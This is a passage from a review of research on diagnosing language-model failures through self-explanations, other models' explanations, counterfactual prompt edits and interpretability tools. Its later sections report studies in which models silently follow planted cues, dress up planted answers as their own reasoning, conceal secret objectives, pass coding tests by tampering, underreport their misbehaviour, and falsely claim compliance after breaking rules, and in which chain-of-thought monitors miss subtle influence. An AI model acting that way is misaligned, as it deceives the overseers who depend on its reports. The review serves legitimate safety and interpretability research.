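# Diagnosing AI failures by the model's own explanation, by another model and by interpretability tools

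## What it means to diagnose a model's failure

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, give wrong answers and ignore instructions. When they work as agents, using software tools over many steps, they sometimes do damage. These failures are harder to explain than those of ordinary software because nobody writes a language model's behaviour line by line. Developers train a neural network on very large amounts of text, which produces billions of numbers, called weights, with no comments explaining what any of them is for.

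Investigators can look for the cause of a failure by asking the model that failed, giving a record of the failure to a different model, or using interpretability tools to examine the network's internal activity while it processes text. Any of these methods may produce a claim about the cause. The claim counts as a diagnosis if it is specific enough for someone to change the supposed cause, run the model again and see whether the failure goes away. "The model got confused" is not a diagnosis because it doesn't identify anything that someone could change.

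### One wrong answer, tested

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a prompt asks Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain a 50-line animation script. The script contains a function `randomNum(max, min)`, which returns `Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min`. `Math.random()` produces a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. For `randomNum(10, 2)`, multiplying by 10 and rounding down gives a whole number from 0 to 9. Adding 2 makes the correct range 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gives it as 2 to 9.

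Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can bring different answers, and saying that a model "usually" makes an error requires measuring how often it does. The researchers drew 30 responses and had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answer the same yes-or-no question about each one, which was whether the response treats `max` as the upper limit of the output. A model used in place of a human grader is called an AI judge, and its verdicts depend heavily on the wording of the question. Here a response that gives no range also counts as a "no", so the error rate could in principle fall partly because more responses leave out the range. The judge found the error in 26 of the 30 responses.

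The proposed diagnosis is that the parameter names mislead the model. `max` and `min` look like the two ends of a range, but in this function one is a multiplier and the other is an offset. If the diagnosis is right, neutral names should remove the error even though the arithmetic stays the same. The researchers renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, left the rest of the code alone and drew 30 new responses. Only one of them had the error. If the names made no difference, a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a billion tries. Changing one part of the input and rerunning the model in this way is called a counterfactual edit.

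The investigation, which Claude Opus 4.6 carried out inside an automated pipeline called CHIVE, went on to further edits:

| Change to the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| `max`, `min` become `a`, `b` | 3% |
| Only `max` becomes `a` | 17% |
| Only `min` becomes `offset` | 7% |
| Names become `multiplier`, `offset` | 10% |
| Names become `range`, `offset` | 20% |
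| Names become `upper`, `lower` | 57% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Added comment says what each parameter does | 73% |
| Added request to find bugs | 43% |

These numbers narrow the diagnosis. The error nearly disappears when only `min` is changed, so `max` causes little of it without `min`. Using `upper` and `lower` brings much of the error back, which fits the idea that the suggestion of two bounds is what matters. The numbers also rule out the explanation that the long script distracts the model, because showing the function by itself does not help.

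Another rival explanation was that the model avoids pointing out bugs in a user's code. The investigator marked it as refuted because 43% of responses were still wrong after an explicit request to find bugs. That verdict seems too strong, since the request halved the error rate, and the experiment doesn't show whether it did so by overcoming some reluctance or by prompting a second look at the arithmetic. Karvonen and colleagues treat only the measured rates as ground truth, and they expect many of the pipeline's written explanations to be partly wrong or to miss an important cause.

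All of these explanations sounded reasonable before the reruns. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model could name roughly the right cause of almost any odd behaviour within 10 to 100 guesses. Telling which guess is right is harder. For example, the explanation "the model forgot to add the offset to the upper limit" only describes the error again, and it would fit equally well with 26 wrong answers after the renaming or with 1. Because it doesn't predict how any edit would change the answers, no rerun can count against it, and nobody could use it to foresee the next mistake.

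Researchers can also use such predictions to score explanations in bulk. They collect edits that changed a behaviour and edits that did not, and ask a predictor to estimate the probability that each one mattered. A common score is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen edit that mattered gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen edit that did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking scores 1. If renaming the parameters mattered and removing the surrounding script did not, a predictor that gives them 0.8 and 0.3 ranks the pair correctly, and so does one that gives them 0.4 and 0.1, because AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates.

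### Noticing, locating, explaining, fixing

People often treat four tasks as one: noticing that a model failed, locating where it went wrong, explaining the cause, and fixing it. Success at one task does not guarantee success at the next. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) makes much the same distinctions for agents.

A model's failure can be hard to notice. A conventional program often halts with an error message where it fails, whereas an agent can continue without warning to a wrong or unsafe result. Gemma's answer about `randomNum` looks correct to a reader who does not do the sum.

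Locating a failure requires a transcript, the full record of a run with its prompts, reasoning text, tool calls and outputs. Huo and colleagues write that in a run of 50 to 200 steps, a wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50, after many later decisions have built on it. A single answer also has a point where it goes wrong. According to the CHIVE investigation, Gemma works through the function correctly, multiplying, rounding down and adding, but then contradicts those steps when it summarizes the range. That finding is useful, but someone who had only that would still not know about the parameter names.

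A correct explanation also doesn't always lead to a fix. A programmer who knew that the names mislead the model might sensibly add a comment saying what `max` and `min` do, but 73% of responses were still wrong with that comment (see the table). Renaming the parameters works for this script but leaves the model just as prone to the mistake in other code. Huo and colleagues describe a similar problem with agents that retry a task after feedback. A vague diagnosis gives the agent too little information, and a very specific one may not apply to related failures. A fix can also work without an explanation, as the request to find bugs did when it removed half the errors before anyone had established why.

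A fluent explanation is also a poor sign of sound judgment. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models judged which answer came from a seventeen-year-old, then explained their choices after learning the truth. The model that described the bias behind its judgments most fluently was also the most influenced by it. The models kept no memory between sessions, so explaining a mistake in one could not have improved the next. The study does not show whether a model would do better on a second try in the same conversation, right after explaining its mistake.

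### Causes in the prompt, in the computation and in training

Gemma misstates the range because of the parameter names. This explanation is correct, but it only identifies a cause in the prompt. Another explanation would describe how the network combines those names with the arithmetic internally and arrives at the wrong sentence. It would draw on the model's activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes a text. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed while the model is in use, activations change with every input.

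A third answer would concern training. Gemma may have learned from a lot of code in which functions with parameters called `max` and `min` do return numbers between the two, though nobody has checked. The cause can also arise later, during fine-tuning, when developers train an existing model further on a smaller set of chosen examples to change its behavior.

Karvonen and colleagues state that their explanations are confined to the level of the prompt. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) starts from the limitation that editing a prompt isolates a change in behaviour, but it remains difficult to understand how the internal computation produces that change.

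One real failure has evidence at all three levels. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) examined a prompt that had drawn a reply in Russian, using a tool that converts the model's activations into short written descriptions. The idea that the user's first language was really Russian appeared repeatedly in these descriptions. The prompt mentioned vodka, an obvious possible cause, but the idea appeared before that point in the text.

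An edit to the prompt supported this reading. The model still answered in Russian when "vodka" was replaced with "champagne", so the reply did not depend on that word. The researchers learned something about the model's internal state from the descriptions, but not where that state came from. They followed this lead to the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with responses still in the original language.

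An investigator who examined only the activations could have been right about the model's state without learning that the training data was faulty, and one who found only the faulty data would not have known why this particular prompt brought out Russian and another one Arabic. The tool's descriptions also needed support from other evidence. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) warns that the tool sometimes invents details, and says the company's researchers read its output for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods.

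### What each investigator can see

A self-diagnosis comes from the model that failed, either in the same conversation or in a fresh context where it reviews its earlier output. A cross-model diagnosis comes from a model with different weights, which may belong to the same family (sharing architecture, training data or ancestry with the failed model) or come from another developer.

| Investigator | What it has | What it lacks |
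|---|---|---|
| Failed model, same conversation | The whole conversation, with the failure as its own earlier turn | Distance from its own answer; a view of its training data |
| Same model, fresh context | The same weights, and as much of the transcript as someone supplies | Anything missing from that copy |
| Model of the same family | The supplied transcript, and a partly shared training history | The failed model's weights and activations |
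| Model from another developer | The supplied transcript, and a more separate training history | The failed model's weights and activations |
| Interpretability tools | Activations, and with some tools the weights | The training data; usually, a plain statement of cause |

No row includes the result of a counterfactual edit. Anyone who can rerun the failed model can get such a result, no matter which investigator proposed the diagnosis.

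The main reason to ask a model why it failed is that it may have privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. Without privileged access, the model has no advantage over any other reader of the transcript, and it may be biased.

Many transcripts include a chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. It looks like inside information, and any reader of the transcript can use it, but it can be wrong about the cause. Karvonen and colleagues describe a prompt that asks Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and in its chain of thought it said it chose the show because it had been a big hit. The show was first in the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, the model chose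 it in 4 of 30 responses.

People make the same kind of mistake. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports that 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour using general theories about what plausibly causes what. They proposed that a report should count as self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outside observer's guess.

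*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that their conclusion confuses the causes of a decision process with the process itself, which is the proper object of introspection. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) compared participants with observers on choices between homes and between films. Participants' accounts of how they had chosen were more accurate than those of observers who had seen every choice.

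## Whether a model reports a planted cause of its answer

Nisbett and Wilson knew that their shoppers' explanations were wrong because the stockings were identical and the experimenters had laid them out. Researchers test language models in a similar way. They put a possible cause into the prompt, confirm that it changes the answer, and check whether the model's explanation mentions it.

### The planted-cue experiment

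Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the experiment on 12 reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. It has four steps:

1. The model answers a four-option question with nothing added.
2. Young adds a cue that favours one of the wrong options, say C, and the model answers again. One such cue states that a Stanford professor with expertise in the subject believes the answer is C.
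3. The cue counts as an influence only if the model chose C with it and something else without it.
4. For those cases alone, an AI judge reads the chain of thought and decides whether it acknowledges the cue.

The researcher runs the question with and without the cue, which is a counterfactual edit, and so knows what changed the answer before reading the explanation. Young's five written cues changed 10,276 answers, and the chain of thought acknowledged the cue in 7,161 of them (69.7%). This rate excludes cases where the cue had no effect, since there was then no influence to report.

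In 2023 Turpin and colleagues added biases to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that these shifted models' answers without appearing in the explanations. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of cue. Young gives the rates at which the models reported the cues as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

Young also tested DeepSeek-R1 with the same six kinds of cue and found an acknowledgement rate of 74.8%. This doesn't establish a trend, because Young worded the cues more explicitly and used a judge with a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the company serving the model may have updated it in the meantime.

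The choice of judge makes a large difference by itself. Young scored the same answers twice, once with Claude Sonnet 4 and once with a keyword search that passed unclear cases to a panel of three models:

| Cue in favour of the wrong option | Answers it changed | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
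| A professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A metadata tag gives it as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got it by unauthorized access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods differ by 43 points when the planted cause is a professor's opinion. The keyword search accepts any chain of thought that repeats the opinion, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning relied on it. A model can pass the keyword search but fail Claude Sonnet 4's check by mentioning the professor and then building a separate argument for the professor's answer. Such a mention is not enough for a diagnosis, which has to name the cause of the answer.

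By Claude Sonnet 4's count, the models acknowledged the cue in their reasoning at rates from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale), and model size explained little of the difference. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the cue, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged it in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers, so an investigator who could read only the answers would have found no acknowledgment.

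### Newer models and less obvious cues

In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They kept only science questions that the model could answer at least half the time, because a model that is guessing might sensibly take a hint. When a tag beside the question stated a wrong answer outright, all eleven chose that answer more often than they did without the tag, and often didn't say why. The rate at which a model followed the tag without saying so, minus the rate at which it picked the same option without the tag, ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5.

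Dhoot and colleagues then made the cue harder to read by requiring the model to work out an arithmetic expression to learn which option the cue favoured. For most models, the rate of following the cue without disclosing it fell close to the no-cue rate. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of these cues but almost always disclosed doing so. Emmons and colleagues, who devised this comparison in 2025, argue that a network can do only so much computation before it has to write something down, so a cue that takes many steps to decode forces those steps into the chain of thought. Dhoot and colleagues can't rule out the simpler explanation that models are less inclined to follow a cue once they have spelled it out.

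Many real causes can affect a model's answer without step-by-step reasoning. The names `max` and `min` could mislead Gemma without it needing to write anything about them.

Training also affects what a model does with a cue. Dhoot and colleagues tested OLMo 3 at successive stages of training, using the intermediate versions its developer publishes. After the stage that teaches the model to imitate example answers, it followed cues most often and was most open about doing so. In some transcripts, it worked out the right answer, noticed that it conflicted with the planted one and said it was giving in. After the next stage, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, it followed cues less often. When it did follow one, it tended to construct a derivation leading to the planted answer and present it as its own insight. The experiment covered one model family and 100 questions.

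Agents also take in information through tools, and models seem to report its influence less often. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models two-sided questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with evidence of which side the user would prefer. The evidence appeared in the user's message or in text from a tool, as either a plain summary or raw material such as emails. In all 15 models, the chain of thought recorded a decision to suit the user more often when the evidence was in the user's message, and more often when it was a plain summary.

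The researchers calculate the share of answers that silently follow the preference by multiplying the share that follow it by the fraction of those that don't record the decision. For example, a model that follows the preference half the time and records 60% of those decisions follows it silently in 20% of cases. Depending on the model, silent following was 3 to 21 percentage points more common when the preference came from tool text than when it came from the user's message. An instruction to attribute all information to its source narrowed this gap in seven models, but in four of them mainly because they silently followed the user's message more often.

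The evidence that the user's preference caused the answers is weaker here than in Young's experiment. About half of the answers matched the preference, but there were only two sides to choose from, so some may have matched by coincidence.

### Asking the model afterwards

Someone diagnosing a failure would normally ask the model about it instead of relying on its first response to mention the cause. Mehta (2026) tested eleven models both ways in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* Their first responses mentioned a planted hint 20.7% of the time, counting responses the hint didn't change. When Mehta then asked whether they had noticed any hints, they answered yes 99.4% of the time.

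Mehta concludes that the models had seen the hints and chosen not to report them. But the original question was still in the conversation, so a model could have found the hint by rereading it. Its "yes" therefore doesn't establish that it noticed the hint when it first answered, or that the hint influenced its answer.

Mehta also told models to look for hints before they answered. The models then reported every hint, but they also reported hints in 68.2% of control responses, where the questions had none. That percentage may be too high, because Mehta counted reports by searching for words such as "hint", which could also match a model saying that it found no hints. Still, a prompt that presupposes a cause is a poor way to find out whether there was one.

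Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, planted the cause in the model's own reasoning. When asked to list the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, for example, models included Einstein more than 99% of the time. The researchers then inserted a thought about avoiding Einstein at the start of the model's reasoning, with either a plausible reason (pseudoscientific groups had exploited his name) or an extreme one (hatred of humans). Across 50 such lists, the expected item usually disappeared. The researchers then asked the model why it had left the item out.

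| Model | Gave the planted reason, plausible version | Gave the planted reason, extreme version |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2% | 1.0% |

The models usually gave a respectable reason instead, such as wanting to cover a range of fields. The paper is inconsistent about whether models were asked only about responses that had dropped the item. If they were asked about all responses, the rates for DeepSeek-R1 are too low, because 26% to 44% of its lists still contained the item. The difference between the columns is harder to dismiss. Qwen3-235B could evidently access the inserted thought, since it usually repeated the plausible version, yet it repeated the extreme one less than a fifth of the time. Models also tend to rate an action more favourably when it appears as their own, which would push the results in the same direction.

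### Asking the model for the edit

An investigator needs to know what change to the input would change the answer, and a model could state this directly instead of explaining its answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked seven models to do this. In one task, the model reads a person's age and education and predicts whether that person earns more than $50,000. There are 1,920 combinations, so the researchers ran the model on every one and mapped where its prediction changes. They then asked the model to revise a case so that it would have predicted the opposite, and gave it the revised case in a fresh context to check whether it did.

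With no further instructions, the models nearly always produced a revision that worked, but it was usually too large to be useful. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to change the details of a house so that o3 itself would predict a price above $1.5 million. In 46% of cases it gave the biggest house the task allowed, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. Such a house is obviously expensive, so the answer doesn't show where o3's predictions cross $1.5 million.

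When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would flip the prediction, the models often made changes too small to flip it. In the income task, the share of revisions that flipped the prediction fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and tasks, the models found the smallest sufficient change only 14.9% of the time. In the heart disease task, a doctor given an answer with too small a change could wrongly conclude that slightly lower blood pressure would have changed the prediction.

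Mayne and colleagues checked several possible reasons for the failures. o3 picked the closest of four cases every time, so measuring the size of a change wasn't its obstacle. Unstable predictions didn't explain the failures of Llama 3.3 70B, because 91.4% of its failed revisions failed under all 50 rewordings of the prompt. The most telling evidence comes from 30 chains of thought by a version of DeepSeek-R1, in which the model never tried to predict its own answer and often wrote about the boundary as if it belonged to another model. Explicitly telling it to predict its own answer raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

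The researchers point out that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* tested explanations of a bias that the models already had. Its three texts, by writers aged 17, 28 and 45, don't fit age stereotypes, because the teenager's is the most formal and the oldest writer's is about hockey tickets. DeepSeek V4 attributed the teenager's text to one of the adults in 90% of trials. It matched 23% of texts to the right writer, compared with 33% expected from guessing, and its stated confidence averaged 88%. After learning who wrote each text, it used some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations.

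A model that makes more mistakes has more bias to admit, but that can't fully explain the difference, since GPT-4o did almost as badly, with 25%, and used the word in 2 of 114 explanations. The evidence is also thin, with only three texts and a word count instead of a close reading. The models gave their explanations after the researcher had supplied the right answers, when any reader could see that formality had pointed to the wrong ones. DeepSeek V4 could therefore say so without knowing how it had made its own judgments.

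### Training a model to confess

If models leave causes out partly because training never rewarded including them, developers can change the reward. In December 2025 Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI published a method called confessions, which they tried on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. The model first answers as usual. A separate system message then prompts it to report how well it followed its instructions, whether it cut corners and what it was unsure about, as eWeek describes in *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest*. Another model scores this report for completeness and accuracy.

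The score for the confession doesn't depend on the quality of the answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior*, the model is rewarded for honesty even if its original answer was deceptive. Suppose the model passes a coding test by tampering with it. Under a single score, it could lose the reward for passing if it admitted this. With separate scores, it can keep that reward and get another for confessing.

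*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, DeepLearning.AI's account of the work, gives results for 12 evaluations. In 11 of them, the model confessed at least half the time when it misbehaved. Across five evaluations of hallucination (stating invented facts), the model hallucinated and confessed in 39.2% of cases and did neither in 42.2%. If the remaining 18.6% were all hallucinations that it didn't confess, it confessed to about two thirds of its hallucinations.

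A model can confess only what it recognizes as a failure. If it mistakes an invented fact for a real one, even a sincere confession will leave out the error, and a larger reward for sincerity won't change that. Gemma could honestly report that it had explained the script as requested, even though its explanation included the wrong range. Confessions should therefore work better for shortcuts that a model takes knowingly than for mistakes. Even a complete confession may show that the model broke a rule without explaining why.

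Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, got a strong effect from much narrower training. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which the model answers a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then says truthfully whether its answer was correct. They then gave it longer tasks with a secret objective, such as booking only American Airlines flights despite the cost, and told it to keep the objective confidential. The original model always denied having a secret objective, while the fine-tuned model almost always admitted it and made false admissions in at most 1% of the runs without one.

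This is good evidence about the model's willingness to disclose but weaker evidence about its self-knowledge, because the objective was in the prompt and the model only had to repeat it. Li and colleagues found that the model described what it had been told to do whether or not it had succeeded.

Admissions can also be false. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B admitted to four traits that nobody had trained into it, including self-promotion and inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on 2.5% or fewer. (An admission of inventing citations may well be true of any language model, trained to do it or not.)

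Models report little of their own misbehaviour when reporting is optional. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, gave four models a tool for reporting their misbehaviour as it occurred. When they could choose whether to use the tool, the models reported about 16% of the cases that a GPT-5 judge had flagged. When they were rewarded for using it, they made more reports than there were cases, but still reported none of the serious cases.

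Agents' closing reports vary just as widely. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) examined the reports that agents wrote after breaking a rule. Gemma 4 26B claimed to have complied after 12 of 20 violations. Qwen 3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never made this claim, though there were only 10 and 5 runs to judge, respectively. Models that broke rules more often also tended to disclose their violations less.

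### Whether an incomplete explanation is worth having

Advait Sarkar argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) that a model's account of its output is not an explanation, because it does not reflect the process that produced the output. On this view, getting models to report the planted cause more often would not help much, since the report would still be separate text that happened to match the cause.

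Barez and colleagues (2025) take a milder position in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. According to Zaman and Srivastava (2025) in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Barez and colleagues accept that a chain of thought is useful for communication and monitoring but want further checks, including causal tests tied to the model's internals, before anyone relies on it.

Zaman and Srivastava reply that critics confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. A network's computation is spread over many parts, and a short text has to leave most of it out. To test this, they took chains of thought that had failed a planted-cue test and replaced them with an ellipsis. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one setting it changed 60%. So at least some of these texts helped to produce the answer even though they never mentioned the cue.

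They also sampled each model's response to the same prompt many times. With the professor cue, Gemma 3 4B had close to a 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two models stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference for cues in metadata.

These results count against Sarkar's strong claim, but they help an investigator less, because an investigator usually reads only one explanation. If a few of 16 explanations mention the professor, the investigator has no way to tell that those are the ones to believe. Explanations that are only occasionally right are still useful, because repeated sampling gives the investigator a list of candidate causes to test, each with an edit. Some experiments also find that self-explanations help an observer predict what a model will do.

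### Causes nobody planted

A planted-cue experiment can catch a model leaving out a cause that the researcher already knows. In an ordinary failure nobody knows the cause beforehand, and a model that reliably reports planted cues may not report other causes as reliably. A model that always mentions the professor can cite a sentence in its prompt, but it may still be unable to tell that a parameter name misled it, or that it chose a show because the show came first in a list.

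Even within these experiments, detection can depend on the form of the cue. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan, 2026) compared nudges phrased as casual asides with direct instructions to act on the nudge and hide it. The asides still shifted behaviour, but in two of four settings monitors detected the influence 41 to 46 percentage points less often than with direct instructions. Adding a system prompt like one a developer might use to reduce bias cut detection further, to as low as 5%, while the influence remained.

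Models are even less able to report causes that lie in their training. The half-translated training examples that led Claude Opus 4.6 to reply in Russian were not in the conversation, so the model had no record of them to report or omit.

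## Prediction tests of self-explanations, other models' explanations and tools

Prediction tests measure whether an explanation of a model's answer helps a reader predict what the model will do when the input changes. A correct explanation should improve these predictions, which researchers check by running the model on the changed input. Researchers can apply the same test to a model's own explanation, another model's explanation or the output of an interpretability tool. Unlike planted-cue experiments, prediction tests don't require them to know a cause beforehand.

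Yanda Chen and colleagues formalized the test for language models in 2023. It measures what they called counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation lets a reader predict the model's outputs on inputs that differ from the original.

### How much an explanation helps a reader

A reader may predict correctly without having learned anything from the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore had readers make each prediction twice, once without the explanation and once with it. Their score, Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

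NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose readers predict 70% of a model's answers correctly without its explanations and 80% with them. They gain 10 percentage points out of a possible 30, so the NSG is 33%. Explanations that allowed perfect prediction would score 100%, ones that didn't change accuracy would score 0%, and ones that lowered it would score below zero.

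The researchers tested 18 models from five families on yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will soon leave, or whether a car should swerve from one group of pedestrians into another. Each model gave a decision and an explanation. Five models then served as readers and predicted that model's decision on a second case from the same dataset, which usually differed from the first in one or two features. For example, if two patients differ only in age and the model diagnoses heart disease in the first but not the second, its explanation of the first diagnosis should have mentioned age.

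Across 7,000 such pairs, explanations from all 18 models helped. NSG ranged from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B, the smallest model, to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. With GPT-5.2's explanations, the readers' accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, an NSG of 34.7%. Even perfect explanations could not have reached an NSG of 100%, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. A reader who always knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for its explanations.

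Mayne was also the first author of the 2025 experiment in which models rarely found the smallest change that would flip such a decision. The two results are compatible, since a model can name the features that matter without being able to identify exactly where its decision changes.

Some of the gain came from correcting the readers' bias toward predicting that the decision would change. Without explanations, one reader, gpt-oss-20b, predicted a change in 35.4% of the cases where none occurred, and the explanations cut this to 18.2%. Mayne and colleagues count this reduction as a benefit of the explanations, but an explanation could also reduce such errors just by making the original decision sound settled, without naming the right feature.

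NSG also varied widely by subject. It was 42.8% on diabetes cases and only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on the dilemmas, meaning its explanations made the readers' predictions worse.

In roughly 5 to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five readers predicted wrongly after seeing the explanation. The researchers call these explanations highly misleading, though their count includes cases where the readers would have been wrong without the explanation too. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight, explaining that when the numbers were equal it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men. A reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue straight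 again.

People may benefit less from explanations than AI readers do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. After the volunteers read GPT-4's explanation of its answer to a related question, their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. One participant changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a plausible detail in the explanation that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer.

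In the same study, weak AI judges improved by about 30 percentage points and stronger ones by about 15. Part of this gain may not reflect better understanding. On one set of questions, the weaker judge scored 40.5% before it saw any explanation, which is worse than flipping a coin, probably because it could decline to guess and refusals counted as errors. If so, an explanation that only made the judge more willing to guess would have raised its score. The size of the gain also depended on how the researchers constructed the follow-up questions.

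### Putting another model's explanation in its place

Any sensible explanation might help a reader, regardless of its source. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. They used the three best models in each family, and only readers from outside both families.

| Family of the model being predicted | NSG with its own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation | Advantage of its own, in points |
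|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

(Some advantages differ by 0.1 from the difference between the columns because of rounding.)

Models' own explanations were better than the substituted ones in every family, and these differences are all unlikely to be due to chance. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged access to their own decision-making. However, the substituted explanations still provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of it did not depend on that access.

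Each model in the experiment explained only its own answers, so the results don't show how well one model could investigate another's. For instance, if GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both diagnosed heart disease, Claude's explanation of its own diagnosis could be used in place of GPT-5.2's. That would help a reader only as far as the two models weighed the patient's features similarly. A model asked to investigate could also examine the target's other answers, consider its known habits and propose edits to test, so it might do better than these figures suggest.

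However, the substitution was possible only where another model gave the same answer. This excludes mistakes that only one model makes, where another model's reasons would be least likely to match. The figures may therefore overstate how well other models explain unusual failures.

### Explaining unexpected behaviour in open conversations

The patients in these datasets have a handful of listed features, and the model's decision is yes or no. A real prompt may run to several pages, and almost anything in it could be the cause. Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), the pipeline that investigated Gemma's `randomNum` error, to study behaviour of this kind. It has four steps:

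1. Sample: the target model answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations between users and chatbots, 30 times each.
2. Screen: an investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour. It also writes the yes-or-no question that will measure how often the behaviour occurs, and this question stays the same from then on.
3. Investigate: the investigator edits the prompt, draws new responses and measures the change. A thorough investigation runs about 10 to 15 such experiments.
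4. Verify: an AI judge reads the experiments and scores how well they support the proposed explanation.

A full investigation costs about $1.90 in fees for the investigator and judge, or $0.90 with fewer experiments, fewer responses and less checking. These figures exclude the cost of running the target model. The researchers found that Qwen3.5-397B, an open model, could investigate successfully for less than a tenth of what Opus cost.

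At these prices, anyone who can rerun the target model has little reason to rely on a prediction. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this and use prediction as a stand-in for harder cases where no clean edit exists, such as determining whether a model behaved differently because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested.

Each investigation supplies up to four claims, each stating that a particular edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers label a claim true if the edit changed the rate by 50 points or more and false if it changed it by 15 or less, and exclude the rest. The false claims are not easy to spot, because the investigator thought each of those edits worth testing.

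### Tools that read activations

The researchers then asked whether interpretability tools help with such predictions. A predictor model read the transcript and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs, it could call one of three tools up to five times. Each tool reads the target's activations. An activation oracle answers questions about the activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in ordinary text, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them into labelled features.

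The table gives the AUROC for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B, where guessing would score about 0.5:

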